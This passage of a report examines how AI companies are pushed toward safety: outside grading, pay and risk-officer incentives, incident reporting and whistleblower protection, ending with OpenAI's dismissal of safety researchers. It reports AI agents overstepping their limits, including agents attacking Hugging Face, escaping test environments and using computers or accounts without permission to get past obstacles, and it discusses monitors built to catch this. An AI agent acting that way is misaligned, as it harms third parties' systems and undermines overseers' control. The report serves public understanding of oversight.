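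| Publish a plan for controlling AI as capable as people or more so (July 2025) | Every company | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three |
| Answer the institute's survey (December 2025) | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Only Meta had |
| Make danger thresholds measurable (December 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Reviewers asked all three again |

Companies mostly made the changes that demanded least of them. Publishing a policy or filling in a survey takes a few people a few weeks, while committing to a measurable danger threshold might one day require a company to hold back a valuable model. Expensive trials that measure how much a model helps real people with dangerous biology seem to have become rarer. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only ones. A year later, reviewers found none for any of the companies' leading models.

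Even the improvements may have had other causes. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the company stopped departing staff from criticising it. Five companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, and they might have done so even if nobody had graded them.

A company's grade can also rise while its commitments weaken. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. In the same period the company gave up its commitment to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions and its provision for outside checks, and these evidently outweighed the lost commitment. A company that wanted a higher grade could conclude that lengthening its framework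 would help more than making it stricter.

Companies can also refuse to take part. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for the latest one, in which it fell from fourth place to seventh. By contrast, the head of a nuclear company that stopped cooperating with INPO would have to explain the decision to other chief executives and to the company's insurer.

### The publisher's own position

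The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral about the grades it gives, because low grades help its case for regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of the July 2025 results that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that binding safety standards are the only solution. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), he complains that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

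The institute's views also affect what it measures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. A company could test its models thoroughly and still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

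On the other hand, the institute publishes its evidence, so readers who distrust the grades can look up what each company did and judge for themselves. The institute chose the graders, but they are outside experts, mostly university researchers. The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that an index built on documents may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

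Still, a developer that dislikes its grade can dismiss it as the work of a campaign group. INPO avoids this problem by staying out of public campaigns for nuclear power, because it thinks campaigning would make it look less objective. An organisation that wanted AI companies to accept its ratings might have to give up lobbying.

### The standing of safety research

AI researchers may care more about one another's opinion than about an outside grade, and safety research has become more respectable among them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared the suspicion it faced to how people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

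Applications to the MATS training programme have risen sharply, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Sharon Li, who researches safe and reliable AI, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2022 and was a programme chair of ICML, one of the field's main conferences, in 2026.

There is much less evidence that this respect has changed how companies build AI. Applications show that young people want safety jobs, but they don't show whether the people hired can influence a release. There is little public data on how often researchers move between safety and capability teams. In the largest recent move, Anthropic's management transferred more than 100 staff towards safety work, and many of them may have had little choice.

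The index gives a further reason for doubt. Safety research has the highest standing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they have published many papers. They scored above the other companies on existential safety because of this research and their support for outside researchers, but reviewers found that none of the three yet had an explicit strategy for keeping AI under control.

### When reputation is enough

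Reputation seems to change behaviour most when people respect those who judge them, the score measures what matters, and a bad score has consequences. Surgeons cared about how they compared with their colleagues, and their scores counted patient deaths. Nuclear executives are judged by people who run similar plants, and a bad rating raises their insurance bill.

New nuclear companies show how much the last condition matters. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and an adviser to one said it was "too early" to commit. INPO has 45 years of prestige in the industry, but most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have no shutdowns to prevent. Camacho expects insurers to put more pressure on them once they start building.

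AI companies already respect one another's opinions, since their researchers used to work together and they still compete for the same recruits. Engineers from rival developers could inspect one another's test environments, as nuclear staff do, although the antitrust lawsuit would worry their lawyers. The companies would also need to believe that a disaster at one would hurt them all, but at present a developer might reasonably expect to gain customers from a rival's scandal.

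Finding a good measure will be harder. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their AI is below one in a hundred million, the standard he says regulators require of nuclear reactors. He complains that company leaders admit the risk could be as high as one in three and can't justify even that number. Nobody can yet rate companies on this risk the way Pennsylvania rated its surgeons on patient deaths.

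Companies could start by counting things such as how often an agent gets out of its test environment, or how long staff take to notice. But if the count relied on companies to report their own failures, those that looked least carefully would score best. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, and a company that reported an escape promptly would have to score better than one that missed it.

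## Do pay, promotion and internal power improve safety?

A company that counted how often its agents escaped could also use the count to set bonuses and promotions. This might make staff care more about safety, but people who earn more for a low count may report fewer escapes or neglect whatever the count leaves out. The evidence is somewhat better for giving safety staff more power.

### The multitasking problem

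When an employer measures and rewards only part of a job, employees put less effort into the rest. Economists call this the multitasking problem, and the classic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had already given her students test answers to improve her performance rating.

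Suppose that an engineer at an AI company has ten hours to divide between building features and checking that they are safe. Her manager can count the features, which take an hour each, but can't tell how good the checks are. She takes pride in both tasks. An extra hour on either is worth $100 to her at first, and $10 less for each hour she has already spent on it. Without a bonus, she spends five hours on each. With a bonus for each feature, she spends:

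hours on features = 5 + bonus / 20

| Bonus per feature | Hours on features | Hours on checks |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 |
| $40 | 7 | 3 |
| $100 | 10 | 0 |

If an hour of features earns the company $200 and an hour of checks prevents $500 of expected damage, the $40 bonus brings in $400 but causes $1,000 in extra expected damage. The company also pays $280 in bonuses. The engineer cares about safety as much as before. Promotions based on the number of launches have the same effect as bonuses.

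Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an employer can measure some of the work well. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes for the worker's time. Their result depends on the tasks competing, so a company could reduce the problem by paying for a feature only after another team has checked it.

They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weaker ones. At an AI company this would mean a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But the other engineers would have a strong financial reason to launch, and might come to think of safety as somebody else's job. The company would still have to decide whose decision stands when the two groups disagree.

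### Paying for fewer accidents

An employer could instead reward safety directly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, distinguishes two types of incentive programme. Rate-based programmes reward workers for having few reported injuries, for example with a $100 bonus after a year with none. Behaviour-based programmes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) estimated that in 2010, 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14% had behaviour-based ones.

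Workers can earn a rate-based bonus by hiding injuries as well as by preventing them. Several experts GAO interviewed thought hiding was most likely when the injury is minor and the reward is large. A team bonus adds pressure from colleagues, who all lose money if one person reports a cut hand. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), a case study of several industrial facilities, notes that these programmes typically reward supervisors too. The supervisor who should record an injury may therefore also have a reason to leave it out.

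The research is less conclusive than this reasoning suggests. GAO found 26 relevant studies of workplace safety, of which six evaluated incentive programmes and only two looked at their effect on injury reporting. Neither found an effect, and only one examined rate-based programmes. In that study, nurses were asked how often people reported injuries where they worked, and their impressions may have been wrong. Researchers usually can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it. The two studies are therefore weak evidence that bonuses don't reduce reporting, but nobody has shown that under-reporting from bonuses is widespread either.

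One of the six studies assessed the two kinds of programme separately and found fewer injuries with behaviour-based rewards but no effect from rate-based ones. Punishment may also discourage reporting. A study of a large retail chain found evidence that drug tests after accidents made workers less likely to report minor injuries that were easy to hide.

Some customers may unintentionally encourage the riskier kind of bonus by asking manufacturers for their injury rates before signing a contract. Of the manufacturers that customers had asked, 38% had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of contract manufacturers that customers hadn't asked. Other differences between the two groups could explain some of this gap. Still, a hospital that asked AI developers for their incident counts might lead them to reward staff for keeping the counts low.

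American regulators have not banned bonuses tied to injury rates. Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs* reports that in 2018 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration allowed employers to withhold a bonus over a reported injury, provided they took adequate precautions to keep workers free to report, such as also rewarding people for identifying hazards.

### The explosion at Texas City

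In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and its injury rates had looked good. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially dangerous conditions. It also concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refinery processes were safe.

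Even an accurate injury count would have given little warning of an explosion. Most refinery injuries are things like falls and cuts, while explosions come from failures in the equipment or in how people run it. In a year without an explosion, a refinery with faulty alarms may report as many injuries as one with working alarms. Nobody has shown that the bonuses caused the disaster, but they rewarded staff for a number only weakly related to the largest danger.

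An AI company could make the same mistake by paying staff to reduce the number of harmful answers that users report. This might well make a chatbot more polite, but it would do little to show whether an agent would escape during a test. Paying people to find serious faults avoids the incentive to hide them, although it may produce many trivial reports.

### Microsoft and Boeing change their pay

Two large companies changed how they pay staff in 2024 after public failures. After state-backed hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew off one of its airliners in flight, making safety and quality count for more than financial results in its commercial aircraft division.

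Both companies made many other changes at the same time, so it is hard to tell what changing pay achieved. Boeing was also under much closer government supervision, and its culture had problems that a new bonus formula couldn't fix by itself.

The multitasking problem could arise at both Boeing and Microsoft. If Boeing rewards a fall in recorded defects, mechanics have some reason not to record them. Microsoft's reviews rely more on managers' judgement, so they are harder to game by improving a single number. But the reviews will change little if managers give everyone a good mark for attending security training. Executives' pay may matter most through its effect on the budgets and deadlines they set, since an executive who loses money over a breach has a reason to give engineers time to prevent one.

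### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks and AI companies have a similar problem. A trader can earn large bonuses for years from a bet that will eventually ruin the bank, and managers may not be able to tell whether the profits come from skill or from such a bet. Some banks have a chief risk officer who is supposed to stop this. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks take less risk when that officer is powerful.

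They studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings, they scored each one every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
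- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index, using the weights that captured the most variation between banks. Their main measure of danger was:

tail risk = average fall in the bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days

In a year with 250 trading days, this covers the worst 12 or 13 days. Across all years, the average fall on those days was 4.7%.

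Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10.6% lower tail risk, so shares that would otherwise have fallen by 10% on the bank's worst days would have fallen by about 8.9%. This is a useful reduction, but a powerful risk officer didn't make a bank immune. It's also unclear whether these officers kept banks out of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, because the link between the index and holdings of those securities became statistically insignificant after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

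Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, because cautious banks might both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers. A bank's tail risk was about 13% lower after years in which its index was one standard deviation higher. A bank might still have become more cautious and strengthened its controls at the same time. Further tests suggested that this couldn't explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the effects of caution and of stronger controls are very hard to separate.

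Ellul and Yerramilli's data also show that the title of chief risk officer doesn't guarantee high standing in a bank. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, but in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. A bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy regulators and leave the power with its traders. They also cite research that found fewer defaults at mortgage lenders where risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

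Banks didn't seem to learn much from bad experiences. Those with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls than other banks in the following years, and didn't strengthen them any faster. Investors gave them little encouragement to do so, since banks with stronger controls had better share returns during the 2007–08 crisis but not in normal years.

This study does not show that raising the head of safety's pay would, by itself, make an AI company safer. High pay in the study is partly a sign of influence, and the index combines it with five other factors, so nobody can tell which of the six had an effect. The study measured losses to a bank's own shareholders, and a powerful risk officer at an AI company might protect its shareholders very well but still pay too little attention to harm to the public.

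### Who can stop a release at an AI company

The table shows who decided on releases under the safety frameworks of five AI companies as of early June 2026, which gives some indication of how much power their safety staff had. It is based on documents that the Future of Life Institute collected.

| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "Responsible Scaling Officer" approves releases, but the chief executive has the final say | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision afterwards; their power to veto it is unclear |
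| OpenAI | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify | No board committee named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance, but has no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

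None of these companies gives its safety staff a clear final say. One argument for this is that executives have to weigh the benefits of a release as well as its risks, and are responsible for the outcome. The index's reviewers disagree and want OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to overrule the advisory group. But a formal veto would add little independence if the same leaders could replace anyone who used it. It would help more if only the board could dismiss the head of safety.

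Anthropic may argue that a release is acceptable because its model adds little to the danger that rivals already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's rules have an unusual requirement that both the board and the trust explicitly approve the risk report. A second group of people therefore has to review an argument that any company in a race will find tempting.

Sharing information gives other employees some influence too. OpenAI's staff can read summaries of the advisory group's test results and recommendations, and Anthropic shares its uncensored risk reports with many employees. If leaders ignored a clear warning, more people would know and could object or resign. But outsiders don't know how often leaders reject safety advice, or how often safety staff soften it because they expect to be overruled.

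OpenAI's rewritten rules may also cover training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

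This would let safety staff intervene months before a release, when stopping costs less and the model has had less chance to misbehave inside the company. It would also create a multitasking problem if managers rewarded staff for finishing the documents on time. The company would still need someone able to recognize a weak safety case and stop the training run.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

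Safety researchers also need computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of compute never came close to 20%.

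The promise was smaller than it sounded even on paper, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose that this was 100 units and that the company later had 1,000. The team's share of the new total would be:

20 / 1,000 = 2%

OpenAI had also set no yearly schedule for handing over the computing power, so the team couldn't easily show that the company was behind. A stronger promise would have guaranteed the team a fixed share each quarter and control over how to use the chips, and required that the board be told whenever managers took them back.

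More recent commitments are vaguer. In its framework, Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work on risk, but gives no amounts. The European Union, in its code of practice, similarly asks companies to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for the largest risks.

OpenAI now spends a lot of computing power on one kind of safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead. Despite the similar figure, this has little to do with the company's old promise to the Superalignment team. That team was supposed to research how to control much more capable models, while monitoring covers models the company already runs. A company that needs its agents to work safely today also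 has a stronger commercial reason to pay for monitoring than for that research.

### Shares and salaries

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which gives employees a personal interest in each launch. Suppose that an engineer owns $5 million of her employer's shares. She thinks that delaying a model by a month would reduce the company's value by 1%, but would also remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless. The delay would cost her:

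1% × $5 million = $50,000

It would save her an expected loss of only:

0.1% × $5 million = $5,000

The most an employee can lose on her shares is the same whether a disaster harms a thousand people or a billion. If she can sell them soon after the launch, she may lose almost nothing. Making employees hold shares for longer would give them more reason to worry about slow or delayed harms, but they could still lose no more than the shares are worth. Safety researchers who own shares have the same conflict of interest.

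The example shows only the direction of the financial incentive. Many employees would support the delay anyway, and some already have more money than they need. Ellul and Yerramilli also found no link between a bank's tail risk and how strongly its chief executive's pay depended on the share price or on how much that price varied. That comparison covered fewer banks and looked at chief executives rather than staff, but it is a reason not to assume that shares make people reckless.

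Little is publicly known about how pay for safety staff compares with pay for the people who build new models. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, a senior safety job. A single advertisement doesn't show whether a typical safety researcher earns as much as an equally experienced colleague who builds models, especially once shares are included. It is also unclear how much launches count towards bonuses and promotions at AI companies, or whether anyone there has lost a bonus for ignoring a safety problem.

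### Which designs have support

Bonuses for low accident counts have the weakest case. They can reward people for not reporting accidents, and at Texas City they were tied to a number that didn't measure the main danger. Rewards for reporting hazards look better, but only a little research supports them. An AI company could try them cheaply by giving bonuses to engineers who report near misses, including ones they caused.

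The best evidence supports giving a senior risk officer high standing and the backing of an active, knowledgeable board committee. This evidence comes mainly from one industry and can't fully separate cause from effect, but the change would cost an AI company far less than a delayed launch.

The research on multitasking seems to favour modest, fixed pay for safety staff, while in the bank study high pay was associated with effective risk control. A company could follow both by paying its head of safety as much as its head of research, but in salary or in shares that can't be sold for many years, with no bonus for launches. The board, rather than the chief executive, would set that pay. Nobody seems to have tested this combination at an AI company. The chief executive and most of the staff would still have large shareholdings, so the head of safety would need the power to stop a release that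 nearly everyone else had a financial reason to want.

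## Does a good safety culture prevent accidents, and what happens to people who speak up?

A head of safety who can stop a release still has to learn that something is wrong, and someone more junior usually notices first. Whether that person speaks up depends largely on the organisation's culture. Most of the research on culture and accidents comes from older industries such as manufacturing, construction and healthcare, where researchers can compare staff surveys with injury records.

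### What safety surveys predict

In 2009, Michael Christian and three co-authors combined the results of many earlier studies of workplace safety. They examined workers' personalities, attitudes and surroundings, and found that accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to a work group's shared safety climate. Groups whose members said their organisation took safety seriously tended to have fewer of both.

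The link is real but modest. Correlations between climate and accidents mostly fall between about −0.1 and −0.4, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect link. Suppose the correlation is −0.3. Differences in climate then account for 9% of the variation in accidents:

(−0.3)² = 0.09

About 60% of workplaces in the better-scoring half of the survey would have fewer accidents than the typical workplace, compared with about 40% in the other half. The scores could help an inspector decide where to go first, but they're a poor basis for declaring any one workplace safe.

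Part of the correlation also arises because injuries worsen safety climate. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and three co-authors found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. This makes sense, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt may conclude that their managers don't care. The link from climate to injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Some questionnaires also included questions that didn't measure climate, which inflated the results.

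The part of safety climate that best predicted injuries was whether staff thought management was committed to safety. An AI company surveying its staff could ask about that first.

None of this says much about disasters. Suppose that researchers follow 100 chemical plants for five years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major explosion each year. They should expect to see:

100 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.5 explosions

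Explosions are too rare for researchers to correlate with safety culture, so they study cuts and falls instead. Those injuries gave little warning of the explosion at Texas City. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, too few for a similar study of AI catastrophes. The case for safety culture at these companies has to rest on other evidence, such as whether people report the problems they notice and whether anyone acts on the reports.

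### Better teams reported more errors

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Error rates seemed to be higher in the units whose nurses rated their teamwork and leadership more highly, though she had expected well-run teams to make fewer errors.

Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to admit their errors. She sent an assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, and he found the units differed greatly in how openly people talked about mistakes. In some, nurses expected blame and kept quiet. Most of the units where people spoke openly had high recorded error rates.

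The problem is that:

recorded errors = errors made × share reported

If one unit makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 20%, their records show 8 and 4 errors, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson couldn't count the errors that nobody reported. But her finding is a good reason not to read a low count as a sign of safety without knowing how people treat those who report errors.

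### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

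The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting people to report such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
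2. Safety analysts read it for urgent hazards, and may phone the person for details.
3. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the person's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The stamped slip is the person's proof of having reported.
4. The analysts remove other details that could identify anyone.
5. If the hazard needs attention, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymous report goes into a database that anyone can search.

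The FAA has bound itself not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, the person had no other violation in the previous five years, and the incident doesn't show that they were unfit for the job. Accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

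People therefore have a selfish reason to report, and giving them that reason costs the government little. NASA has received more than two million reports. Nobody can tell from these reports how often a given mistake happens, because people choose what to send in, but a single report can be enough to reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch.

Nobody seems to offer AI engineers the same bargain. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access would normally report it to their employer, who could fire them. A neutral body could take such reports from every developer, remove the names and trade secrets, and warn the other developers. It would need staff who could tell which details were commercially sensitive, and the companies would have to trust it with those details.

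People need to take reports of problems seriously even when they trust a system. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured several hospital patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators repeatedly discounted warning incidents, partly because they were too confident in the machine's design.

### Boeing had a system that staff didn't trust

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024.

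Boeing had most of the formal safety measures an expert would ask for, including procedures that followed international and FAA standards and a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. But the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. The procedures were complicated and kept changing, so many employees couldn't explain their own part in them. Some doubted that Speak Up would protect them from retaliation and preferred to report concerns to their own manager, who might also be responsible for the schedule.

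The panel looked closely at the Boeing engineers who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised these engineers' management to make it harder for others to interfere with their work. This helped, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through pay and the order of layoffs.

Pilots can trust the FAA's promise more easily because they know its conditions before they report, whereas an engineer at Boeing had to guess how a manager would react. A written ban on retaliation does little to reduce that uncertainty, especially since retaliation can take the form of a poor pay rise, which could have many other explanations.

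### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing. In *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, he explains that he gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly.

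*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes one agreement that banned disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and made the employee liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. A former safety researcher could reasonably have feared being sued for truthfully describing a rushed test.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI promised not to carry it out. It also released most former staff from the ban on criticism. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. When outsiders raised this a few weeks later, one of its founders said the company would not enforce them against anyone with concerns about safety.

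In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared could be created legally.

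The following month, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. His letter also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of a new model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

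### What staff can report, and to whom

Among the leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published their full whistleblowing policies by July 2026, so outsiders couldn't check what protections the others offered their staff.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting one. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The same protections cover reports of violations of SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their directors about reports at least every quarter.

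The law does part of what the 2024 letter requested, because it covers reports of dangers that aren't illegal. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed that someone had switched off a monitor might not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Reports to journalists, outside researchers or evaluators hired by the company aren't covered. Other laws may protect some of those reports, but an employee would probably need a lawyer to determine which ones.

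### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). In 2026, employees wrote in emails that they worried the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

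*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats that relies on The New York Times, not from OpenAI. If it is accurate, the employees acted as a safety manual would require, but the executives put the release schedule first.

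On 29 October, the date of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors and that they flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. The engineers who built the monitors already knew about this attack, which made it easier to catch than a new one. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring, which the employees had wanted, could have given the company more than a day to intervene.

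### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

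The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives each person's account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't done so.
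- Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that Wang said she opened one of the executive's emails by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had been negotiating a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three writers support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

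OpenAI rejects this account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies, but it hasn't published the details.

OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, since a leaked design could help a rival or a foreign government build a dangerous model sooner. A week after the dismissals became public, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Safety researchers shouldn't be exempt from confidentiality rules, and a company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But many people set their messages to disappear for privacy, so the setting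 is weak evidence of a leak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI could let someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge, review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

The dismissals could discourage reporting even if they were justified, because other employees don't know where the line is. Suppose that six engineers notice the same fault and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is under 2%:

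0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the chance of silence rises to 53%:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The percentages are invented, and in a real company one person's silence often encourages another's, which would make things worse. The three researchers say in their letter that communications about the dismissals have made current staff "afraid to speak". The researchers aren't impartial either, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's employees that would test the claim.

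The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. They seem to have been at least partly wrong, since in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company. But outside evaluators need employees to explain what isn't in the documents, and some employees may now say as little as possible.

### What OpenAI has published about its agents

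By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June. The agents had usually met an obstacle during a task and got around it by using computers or accounts without permission. The affected sites included a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare portal and US government agency websites.

Given Edmondson's finding, OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing a long list of incidents, but less for its timing. Koch and co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Australia's government learned in September about a breach that happened in June. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

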